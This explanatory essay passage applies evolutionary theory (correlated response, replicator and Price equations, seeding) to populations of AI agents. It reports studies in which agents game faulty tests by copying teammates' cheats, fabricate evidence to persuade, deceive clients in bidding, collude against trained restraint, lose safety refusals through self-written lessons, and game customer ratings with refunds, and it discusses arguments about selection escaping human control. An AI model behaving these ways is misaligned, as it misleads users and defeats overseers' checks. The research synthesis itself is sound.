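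The experiment used one model, one kind of problem and one instruction for rewriting prompts, and the researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot. The agents could not trade, talk or set prices. Pilgrim and colleagues describe the design as close to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. The experiment therefore shows that a market rule can produce this result, but not how often real markets do.

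The experiments did not include a market that charged for both errors and tokens, but the reported averages allow a rough estimate. The terse agents used 283 fewer tokens per answer than the careful ones and made 84 more errors per 100 answers. At 1 unit per token, the careful style becomes more profitable once the fine per error exceeds 283/0.84, or about 337 units. If buyers noticed only one error in ten, the fine would have to be ten times as large.

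Bankruptcy can also improve a population's work when payment depends on success. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents with different prompts bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner paid its bid to the agent that took the previous step, and collected any reward the task gave for its own step. An agent could therefore earn money by leaving the problem in a state that others would pay to continue from. The program replaced bankrupt agents and made altered copies of rich ones.

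In an economy of narrowly specialised agents, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. The average run reached 43.9%, below the 51.9% that the same model scores when allowed to attempt whole problems alone. Even so, this economy selected for better answers, unlike the market with token charges, which selected for cheaper ones.

### Correlated response

Accuracy fell in the market with token charges although no rule penalised it. It was a correlated trait, and biologists call this kind of change a correlated response. Russell Lande's equation, given by Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014), describes the change over one generation:

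**Δz = Gβ**

For two traits, this expands to:

**change in trait 1 = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂**

**change in trait 2 = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂**

Here β₁ and β₂ are selection gradients, each the change in relative fitness when one trait increases by one unit and the other stays the same. G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the traits' inherited variances, and G₁₂ is their genetic covariance, which measures how much inherited differences in one trait go with inherited differences in the other. Stinchcombe and colleagues credit Lande and Arnold's *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983) with using these gradients to separate direct selection on a trait from indirect selection through correlated traits.

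Suppose the length and accuracy of an answer are each scaled to have an inherited variance of 1, and their genetic covariance is 0.8. If selection on length is −0.5 and there is no direct selection on accuracy, length changes by 1 × −0.5 = −0.5 and accuracy changes by almost as much, 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4.

A small reward for accuracy may not be enough to stop it from falling. With a selection gradient of +0.2 on accuracy, it still falls by 0.2 per generation. Holding accuracy steady takes a gradient of +0.4, but length then falls by only 0.18 instead of 0.5, a reduction nearly two-thirds smaller.

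In the arithmetic experiment, agents' average accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, probably because language models do better at arithmetic when they write out the steps. The correlation was almost as high in the runs without selection (0.78), so the markets did not create it. But this correlation describes the agents' behavior and is not a measure of genetic covariance, which would require comparing parents' traits with their offspring's. The equation therefore explains the direction of the change here but cannot predict its size.

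The equation also covers only measured traits. If Pilgrim and colleagues had recorded only token use, they would have seen only that it fell by half.

### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The model then trained on the message the majority preferred. A second training method, text feedback, also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

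The next table shows the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model to its untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement. The harm figures are the percentages of messages in which GPT-4o detected each problem, before and after training.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Harms, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
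| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populist language 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populist language 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement 1.0% → 1.4% |

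Most harms rose, but not in proportion to the gains, and some changes were tiny. Qwen produced about four more misleading sales pitches per thousand while winning almost no extra customers. Llama's posts won more approval while containing less disinformation.

The "disinformation" test checked for numbers and other quantitative claims that were not in the source material, so it would miss many other falsehoods. The populism test checked for charged phrases such as "take back", which are less clearly harmful than an invented death toll.

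El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misrepresentation were again more common than in the untrained models, by averages of 19% and 18%. Election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly, so the increases in populist language and misrepresentation look more robust than the other effects.

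People, like the simulated customers, tended to prefer the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. These comparisons came from only 38 people judging 49 products, so they are weaker evidence than 925 independent judgements. Real customers might also punish false claims that they can check.

El and Zou's experiment tested training rather than selection between agents. The procedure discarded losing messages and changed one model's parameters by gradient steps. In the arithmetic markets, no model learned anything, and only the mix of prompts changed. In the bidding experiment of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents rewrote their own instructions. Restoring the original prompt would turn a "silent calculator" back into an ordinary agent, but El and Zou's models would probably keep their new habits under any prompt.

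The harms might also have a different cause from the loss of accuracy. They could be a correlated response, if confident, vivid writing also tends to include invented details. Or training could favour invention directly, because false claims persuade. El and Zou's results fit both explanations.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found some support for direct selection. Models played the prosecutor in historical London trials and tried to convince a simulated juror, using a fixed list of evidence. Across 8,800 games, fabricating and misrepresenting evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with convincing the juror, after controlling for case strength, model and prompt. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also positively associated with convincing the juror.

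### Do instructions to be truthful help?

El and Zou instructed the models in every prompt to stay faithful to the facts, but the harms still rose. They trained no models without this instruction, so we cannot tell whether the harms would have been worse without it.

When Wei and colleagues rewarded models only for changing a juror's mind, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six in games with a juror who was hard to convince. Before training, a prompt explaining which tactics were acceptable and which were not reduced the number of different bad tactics per game by 6% in one model and 14% in another. As training went on, both models returned to the forbidden tactics, sometimes after correctly identifying them as forbidden in their written reasoning.

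Changing the reward worked better. Penalising each bad tactic, combined with the same guidance, cut the use of these tactics by more than half after 200 training steps. But the models' persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter, far less than without the penalty. Models taught to recognise fabricated evidence did so almost perfectly but used bad tactics about as often as before. Evidently, training for persuasion can reward a model for making a claim even when the model knows it is false.

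Other experiments disagree on how readily a commercial reward produces deception. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), bargaining agents trained only to maximise their own gain became more deceptive. Their language stayed bland, but their offers went past the point at which the other side should have walked away. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no clear change in deception after 50 training steps that rewarded business success. The rate rose by only two points. Wei and colleagues trained for at least twice as many steps, so 50 may have been too few, but the result is still evidence that such rewards don't automatically produce deception.

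### Cheating that spreads by example

An agent can also pick up a bad habit from a teammate without any training or selection. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments, writing down each one's design and predictions in advance. Agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. They were instructed not to write code specially to pass a test and to report any task they could not complete. A program counted as a cheat if it was written specially to pass the faulty test.

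In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, with labels showing which had been accepted. The rates below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used for about 80% of the 20,111 agents (Vaid counts an agent again in each round). The rates come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
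|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A sentence explaining that programs passing the visible tests are accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Vaid suggests two explanations, and both probably contribute. Agents may treat the label as permission, which would explain why changing only the label made such a difference. The record also gives them a working method, which would explain why many agents copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it.

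Vaid then put agents into 12 networks of 256, where each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. On the first of two problems, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

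That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid did not choose at random which agents would have cheating neighbours. Seeing honest teammates fail can also prompt cheating, and in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six such failures. The planted example of cheating spread widely on the networks' first problem, but on the second no agent copied it in 3,055 submissions.

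Warnings helped most when they came early. When an honest agent identified the faulty test and stated the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already labelled as accepted. In the networks, warnings held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

The results also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied some cheats in up to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did at its first attempt. The two experiments used different models, tasks and cheats, so neither supports a general ranking of companies' models.

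### How a habit spreads when no agent is replaced

Copying can have the same effect on a population as reproduction, even when no agents are added or removed. Suppose that 10 of 100 agents cheat, that cheating always succeeds and that honest work always fails. In each round, every agent looks at one other agent at random and copies that agent's method if it worked better than its own. In the first round, about nine of the 90 honest agents will see a cheat and switch, which brings the number of cheats to about 19. The number rises to about 35 in the second round and 58 in the third.

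The general form of this process is the replicator equation, which biologists also use for reproduction. For two habits, A and B, it is

**rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(payoff of A − payoff of B)**

where x is the share of agents with habit A. The factor x(1 − x) appears because a switch requires an agent with one habit to meet an agent with the other. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, proves that imitation follows this equation in a very large population, even when agents compare only their latest payoffs and copy only those who did better.

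The Price equation also applies if we count an agent's imitators as its copies. In the first round of the example, the 10 cheats become 19, so each leaves 1.9 copies on average, while each honest agent leaves 0.9. The selection term is positive even though no agent has died or reproduced.

Real agents do not always copy what works best. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) shows mathematically that an inferior strategy can persist if agents are more inclined to copy common behaviour. Vaid's agents also copied cheats that had been rejected and had earned nothing.

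Hu and colleagues worked out when a rare cheat will spread along a chain of agents, each of which learns from the accepted programs of the one before. They call the deciding quantity the propagation factor:

**R = kθ/u**

Each agent sees k earlier programs. It cheats successfully with probability θ when exactly one of them is a cheat, and succeeds honestly with probability u when none is. If a small share x of the earlier programs are cheats, the chance of seeing one is about kx, so new cheats appear at a rate of about kxθ and honest successes at a rate of about u. The share of cheats among accepted programs therefore becomes about Rx, where R = kθ/u. Much like an infection, cheating grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

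With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, for example, R is 0.6 on a task that agents solve honestly 80% of the time, and the cheat dies out. If they solve it honestly only 30% of the time, R is 1.7 and the cheat spreads. Hu and colleagues saw this pattern in their chains, where honest solutions generally diluted the cheats unless the tasks were hard. Vaid's experiments are an extreme case, because no honest program could pass the faulty test and so every accepted program was a cheat. Teams on ordinary tasks should usually see less copying.

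A cheat can also change as it spreads. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, one cheat became more common after the original cheater had gone, and the code gained more persuasive comments justifying it. When Hu and colleagues showed five of the later programs to another model, Qwen3-235B, it cheated in 83% of the tasks it had initially failed. After seeing five programs from the original cheater, it cheated in only 16%. The comments may explain the difference, but Gemini also wrote the later programs, which may have been easier to copy for other reasons.

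Copying a teammate's cheat does not necessarily give an agent a lasting disposition to cheat. Vaid's experiments did not update the models' parameters. On a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the habit seems to have depended on the conversation, so clearing the conversation would remove most of the habit. Deleting the agent that first cheated would not remove it, because its teammates' programs would still be in the shared record. If developers later trained a model on that record, the cheat could also enter the model's parameters. Vaid leaves open whether this would produce lasting misalignment.

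## Does seeding a population with the intended goals help?

Seeding means starting a population with agents that already have the intended goals or habits. For example, developers could train a model to be honest before they let altered copies of it compete. The seeded habit can last if agents with other habits, while they are still rare, leave fewer copies on average than the seeded agents do. If they leave more, seeding only delays their spread.

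### How much time a seed buys

Suppose that 99% of a population is honest and that deceivers leave 5% more copies than honest agents in every generation. The ratio of deceivers to honest agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, so it reaches 1 to 1 after

**t = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94.2**

generations. Deceivers are therefore the majority by generation 95. A cleaner start helps surprisingly little. If only one agent in 10,000 deceives at first, deceivers still reach half of the population after about 189 generations. The seed has a hundredth as many deceivers but lasts only twice as long.

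If no agent deceives at first, deception can arise only by mutation, and most new deceivers' lineages die out by chance despite their advantage. If the number of copies each agent leaves follows a Poisson distribution, the lineage of a single deceiver with a 5% advantage has only about a 9% chance of surviving. But if mutation produces one new deceiver per generation, the first surviving lineage will start after about 11 generations on average.

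Seeded agents can also disappear by chance. In Pilgrim and colleagues' runs without selection, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding prompts still had descendants after 25 rounds, and in the market that charged for tokens, a single founder usually took over. The risk is greatest in small populations. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes simulated agents that evolved in worlds of different sizes. In small worlds, useful behaviours sometimes disappeared because of early random events or because mutations spread that were harmful in the long run. Larger worlds were more stable.

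Mutation can also gradually remove a goal from a population even when no rival habit has an advantage. If rewriting removes an instruction to be honest from 1% of copies and never restores it, half of the population will have lost it after 69 generations. Selection can limit this loss: if agents with the instruction leave 5% more copies than those without it, their share settles at 79%. But if rewriting removes the instruction from 5% of copies, it eventually disappears despite the same advantage, because 1.05 × 0.95 is less than 1.

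### When a seed can defend itself

A habit that works best when it is common can resist invasion. Suppose agents meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. A cooperator earns 4 points if its partner also cooperates and 0 if its partner defects. A defector always earns 3. If a share *p* of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 4*p* points on average, which is more than 3 only when *p* is above 75%. In a large population, a seed of 80% cooperators will take over, while a seed of 70% will die out.

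Cooperation and defection are both evolutionarily stable in this game, because a lone defector among cooperators earns 3 points instead of 4, and a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 instead of 3. Honesty in the earlier example is not stable, because deceivers do better even when they are rare. Stability can preserve bad behaviour as well as good. The Lausanne robots, for example, kept signalling poison although signalling food worked better.

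In a small population, even a seed above the threshold may fail. If agents leave copies in proportion to their points, the share of cooperators should rise from 80% to 81% in the next generation. But with 20 agents, the share has about a one in six chance of falling below 75%. With 2,000 agents, this practically never happens.

The threshold is lower if cooperators tend to meet one another. With a relatedness of *r*, a cooperator's chance of meeting another cooperator is *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, where *p* is the cooperators' share of the population. At a relatedness of 0.5, a seed needs to exceed only 50% of the population, and at 0.75 or more, a seed of almost any size can grow.

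### Generosity over ten generations

An experiment with language models suggests a threshold of this kind. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half of the agents could give some of their units to a partner, who received twice the amount given. No two agents met more than once, so an agent could not expect a partner to return the favour. But donors could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

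After each generation, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. All the agents in a run used the same model, and each of the three models had five runs of ten generations.

Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally became more generous. Those using GPT-4o became less generous in all five runs, and those using Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable change. Claude's results depended on how generous the first generation was. Its agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in the three runs where cooperation succeeded, and 44% and 47% in the two where it failed.

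Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation fails if it starts below some threshold, but five runs are weak evidence for this. The two runs that failed had the least generous first generations, which would happen one time in ten even if initial generosity had no effect. The first-generation averages also cover all 12 rounds, so they reflect agents' reactions to each other as well as their initial strategies. A better test would assign the initial level of generosity at random and run each level many times. Initial generosity also can't explain the differences between models, because Claude's agents began only slightly more generous than Gemini's.

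Vallinder and Hughes note that they cannot rule out another explanation, mutation bias. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.

### Why generosity needs a defence

Theory of the donor game explains why it is not enough to seed a population with kind agents. Suppose that agents give only to those with a good record of giving. Vallinder and Hughes cite the condition under which this rule can keep out agents that never give:

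**q × b > c**

Here q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is what the donor gives up. In this game, b is twice c, so donors need to know the record more than half the time.

But agents that give to everyone can still spread. When all the others also give, an agent that never checks records earns the same as one that does. Indiscriminate givers can then become common by chance, and once few agents withhold gifts from selfish partners, selfish agents do better than givers. Biologists call indiscriminate givers second-order free-riders, because they leave the work of punishing to others.

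More complex rules avoid this problem by making an agent's reputation also depend on *why* it refused to give. An agent keeps its good reputation if it refuses a selfish partner but loses it if it refuses a generous one. Applying these rules requires information about the partner's past behaviour. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation rose less among Claude agents and no longer rose among Gemini agents.

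In another version of the experiment, donors could give up some of their own resources to take resources away from a recipient. Claude's agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, and their average resources rose. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer resources. The same means of defending cooperation helped one population and harmed the other, so seed agents would need a suitable tendency to punish as well as the ability to do so.

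### Trained restraint under pressure from experience

The donor game's agents had instructions to maximise their own resources, so no one had deliberately seeded their early generosity. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, came closer to testing a deliberately seeded goal. They trained a small Qwen model not to collude, then had eight copies play a game in which they could collude. In a typical version, an agent that colluded gained 20% of its capital if enough others colluded too, and lost 20% if too few did. An agent that did not collude kept what it had. After each of three rounds, all the agents saw what the others had done and earned.

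An agent can expect to gain from colluding if the chance that enough others will join is better than even. The table compares what the agents did with the break-even point, which assumes that each of the other seven colludes independently with the same probability.

| Colluders needed | Others' probability of colluding at which it breaks even | Change in collusion over the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | Rose |
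| 4 | 36% | Rose |
| 6 | 64% | Fell |
| 8 | 91% | Fell, often to near zero |

When four colluders were enough, 77% of untrained agents colluded at first. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, reduced this to 57%. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method compared earlier with evolution strategies, reduced it to 36%. Even GRPO left the population almost exactly at the break-even point. With only eight agents, a lucky first round could easily make collusion look worthwhile.

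In one published run, five of the eight GRPO-trained agents colluded in the first round, meaning that they shared information rather than keeping it, and they succeeded. Seven colluded in the second round and all eight in the third, and several explained that they expected others to do the same. Sharing information need not be harmful, so the experiment is better evidence about whether a trained habit lasts than about whether agents turn against people.

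In another test, Han and colleagues trained models to use a calculation tool for mathematics. They deducted 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. On a hard problem worth 5 points, using the tool improved the expected score if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. On easy problems, it usually made no difference to that chance. The models then worked through easy problems, with a record of their results in the prompt.

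After five rounds, the GRPO-trained model's tool use on hard problems had fallen from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy from 59% to 45%. The model without this training ended higher on both, with 25% tool use and 50% accuracy. Since only the record in the prompt had changed, clearing it would probably restore the trained habit of using the tool.

A third test showed that experience does not always undo training. Agents negotiated over a number, with some assigned to raise it and the rest to lower it. Untrained agents increasingly proposed changes that went against their role, or no change at all, while agents trained by DPO to follow their roles kept doing so through all six rounds. The study doesn't establish why this habit lasted when the others did not. Following the role may have often benefited the agents, so they had less reason to stop.

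### Safety lost as a side effect

An agent can also lose a trained habit even when no reward favours losing it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B that summarised lessons from its past work and used them in later tasks. Before gathering any lessons, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

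The lessons were about repairing software, so this looks like a correlated response, in which advice on completing programming tasks also made the agent more willing to complete harmful ones. Adding unrelated text of the same length would show how much of the drop in refusals came from the lessons' content. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought refusals back up to only 66.9%.

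In this result, the model's behaviour changed even though its parameters stayed the same, because the text around it had changed. A developer who wanted to protect a seed by freezing it would therefore have to protect everything that affects its behaviour, or keep testing the whole agent.

Shao and colleagues also tested a system that searches for better ways to organise the work of several model calls. Of their experiments, this was the closest to evolution, because the search selected for performance on programming problems. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning design generated three answers and combined them, and the combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one. Adding a safety instruction to this step raised the refusal rate to only 13.1%.

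The loss can be gradual or sudden. When models trained themselves on problems they had written, their safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds of conversations, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began using refunds to earn good ratings. Its safety score had collapsed by round 60, although a test at round 50 would have given no warning.

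Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of one or more tasks. They found that goals learnt early could persist and influence goals learnt later. They used gradient training on single agents, so the result doesn't show that an early goal would survive competition between agents.

### Guiding agents towards honesty

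A developer might instead seed how agents revise themselves. *Evolving Deception* tested this with pairs of agents that competed for contracts. Each bidder had a private profile of what it could offer. In one scenario, a client wanted a shopping website within 14 days for no more than $5,000, and neither bidder could honestly promise both. One charged at least $3,500 but needed 21 days, while the other needed 10 days but charged at least $6,500.

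GPT-4o played the client, which saw only what the bidders said. It also played an auditor, which compared their statements with the private profiles. After a session, a bidder reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions once.

With neutral reflection, all six models tested won more contracts and made false claims in a larger share of their turns. For GPT-5, that share rose from 64% to 78% when its instructions did not mention deception. But even before any revision, and without permission to deceive, the models had made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions.

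The researchers compared different kinds of guidance on only three models and ten scenarios, and the bidders' instructions allowed them to misrepresent themselves. Some bidders were advised to win by being the best option and not to lie, while others were encouraged to win at all costs. With the honest advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract and was deceptive in about 40% of its turns, compared with 82% after neutral reflection.

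However, Gemini and Kimi K2 made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session after the honest advice, compared with about 3.7 after neutral reflection. The advice seems to have led them to tell more lies in fewer turns. The paper interprets the increase as extra rhetorical effort, but it defines the measure as a count of false claims.

Honesty guidance also transferred less well. When the researchers applied strategies from one scenario to nine new ones, Qwen3-Max won 67% of contracts after honesty guidance and all of them after deception guidance. That is a difference of only three scenarios, and both kinds of guidance beat the 11% to 22% that unrevised bidders won.

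Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. In the initial test, each bidder made a single statement, so the share of turns with a false claim should equal the share of sessions with one. For Qwen, with deception allowed, the paper reports false claims in 70% of turns and 94% of sessions. In the same test, the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 16%, although the client had instructions to choose one of them. These figures were the baseline for measuring improvement, so the size of any change is uncertain.

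The judging was more reliable. Human experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner in 96% of them. But bidders may have learned what persuades GPT-4o specifically. Using a separate model as the auditor would also have made the count of lies more independent of the client's judgement.

The design also gave bidders little chance to benefit from honesty. The advice warned them that being caught would ruin their reputation, but this did not fit their situation, because the client never saw the private profiles and bidders did not carry a reputation from one contract to the next. Honest bidders might do better in a market where clients checked the finished work and remembered who had misled them.

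The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but the experiment does not show this. The bidders did not reproduce, so the experiment could not test whether a rare strategy would spread among them. A proper test would start with a population of deceivers, add a few honest bidders and measure which type left more copies. A test of seeding would start with honest bidders and add a few deceivers.

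### Goals that offspring inherit

Researchers studied inherited goals long before language models. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman described a simulated world where agents looked for plants, avoided predators and could hide in trees. Each agent had two neural networks, an action network that controlled its movements and an evaluation network that rated its current situation. If a movement led to a better evaluation, the agent became more likely to repeat it.

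Offspring inherited both networks, but only the action network changed during an agent's life. The evaluation network therefore worked as a set of innate goals, which could change only between generations. There was no fitness function, so goals spread when the agents that had them survived and reproduced.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt this world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) because the original study had reported no statistical tests. They ran each type of agent 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 time steps per run.

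| Type of neural agent | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Evolution added only about 60 steps to what agents achieved by learning alone. Populations that evolved without learning did worse than those that moved at random. In these short trials, evolution had little time to improve the goals agents started with. Inherited goals may matter more over longer periods, since 12% of the populations with both learning and evolution were still alive when the trials ended.

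Ackley also tried something close to seeding. According to Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, he noticed that his evolved creatures had failed to use some of the available resources, so he edited their code and put them back. The edited creatures did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted they would last more than 300 generations. The anecdote is second-hand and lacks figures, but it illustrates how a designer can improve every individual by one measure and still produce a weaker population.

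An inherited or built-in goal can also leave out something the population needs. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) gave simulated agents a reward based on energy. The agents became less likely to mate, which the researchers fixed by always rewarding mating itself.

### Seeding once or selecting every generation

Seeding sets the starting mix of agents, whereas a reward or check applied in every generation changes which agents leave more copies. A weak check that continues can therefore achieve more than a nearly perfect one at the start. In the earlier example, where deceivers have a 5% advantage, a single purge that removes 99% of them delays their spread by about 94 generations. A check that removes only 5% of them in every generation, and no honest agents, stops their spread because 1.05 × 0.95 is less than 1.

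That calculation assumes that deceivers cannot learn or evolve to pass the check, but Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass one. A reward for looking honest has the same weakness, because agents with quite different goals can earn it.

Repeated seeding is a compromise between limiting deceivers and keeping useful changes. If developers replaced the whole population with the original mix every 50 generations, the share of deceivers would grow from 1% to about 10% before each reset. Each reset would also erase any useful changes since the last one, unless developers could separate them from the unwanted ones.

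Temporary help can be enough when a behavior spreads on its own above some threshold. In the coordination game, if 60% of agents cooperate, they earn an average of 2.4 points and defectors earn 3, so a bonus of more than 0.6 points for cooperating would make the cooperators' share grow. Once that share was safely above 75%, developers could withdraw the bonus and cooperation would continue to spread. Deceivers with a steady 5% advantage have no such threshold, so deception would start to spread again if developers withdrew a check on it.

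Developers therefore need to know which situation they are in. They could find out by adding a few deceivers to an honest population and seeing whether the deceivers increase, but they would have to repeat the test many times. If a single deceiver with a 5% advantage takes hold only 9% of the time, there is about a 14% chance that none would take hold in 20 separate trials with one deceiver each, and the population would wrongly look safe.

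## Is selection on AI closer to breeding or to natural selection?

Checking every generation can keep a population of agents honest only if someone has the power to apply the check and can judge the results. Researchers disagree about how much of that power people will keep as AI develops. Some expect competition to shape AI systems much as it shaped wild animals. Others think dogs are a better comparison, because breeders decided which dogs had puppies.

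### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made the best-known argument that AI will evolve like a wild species. It has two premises:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning they act in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense. This requires no selfish intent. Lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon be outcompeted. By the same definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly.

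The first premise rests on Lewontin's three conditions. AI agents will vary, because companies and armies will adapt them to different work. They will resemble earlier agents even if no agent reproduces, because developers reuse code, data and designs, and agents can imitate one another. Some will also spread faster than others because they are more useful or only appear to be. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken human control over this process. He predicts that a company whose AI has worked well for months will drop its checks to save money, then let the AI manage bank accounts and staff, and that companies that refuse will fall behind.

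To support the second premise, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The agent told not to get caught can do everything the other can, and it does better whenever breaking the law would benefit it and go unnoticed. If some developers build considerate agents, others can build less considerate ones that outcompete them. Animals evolve to help relatives, or partners who can return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AI systems, because these systems are not related to people and may eventually not need them.

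### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. They think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. In their view, his first premise is true in a broad sense that includes breeding, but his second is true only of blind selection, in which nobody chooses what survives. Hendrycks had set this distinction aside because it makes little difference to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve.

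Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, in which populations can be more or less Darwinian. The framework places each population in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully traits are copied and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Populations of animals with many small inherited differences are textbook cases, while a spreading empire is a marginal one because it grows without clearly reproducing. The table applies some of the dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss.

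| | Wild animals | Farm animals | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mostly small, undirected genetic changes | Mostly the same | Often planned, with some complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | Mainly from parents | From parents that breeders choose | From earlier versions and from rivals' ideas |
| What decides who is copied | Survival and mating | Breeders | Developers, customers and regulators |

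Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Even if all the variation were random, people would still choose what to keep with a goal in mind. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, which makes current AI domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Breeders have made many dogs gentle by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding, and developers likewise try to remove AI systems that seem deceitful or power-seeking. But Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, because people also bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI.

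Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition need not take control of selection away from humans, because flying and nuclear power became safer despite commercial and national rivalry. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed Pan Am's poor security, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can fail in more ways than a reactor can, and that engineers understand it less well.

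Those examples depend on customers and courts noticing failures. In the simulated market that charged for tokens, nobody paid for accuracy, and accuracy collapsed even though people had written every rule. Controlling which agents get copied is therefore not enough to control what they become.

An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. A Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The digital organisms that played dead had no prior aim, yet faster copying built up in them unnoticed for a time, and copying speed is much easier to measure than selfishness.

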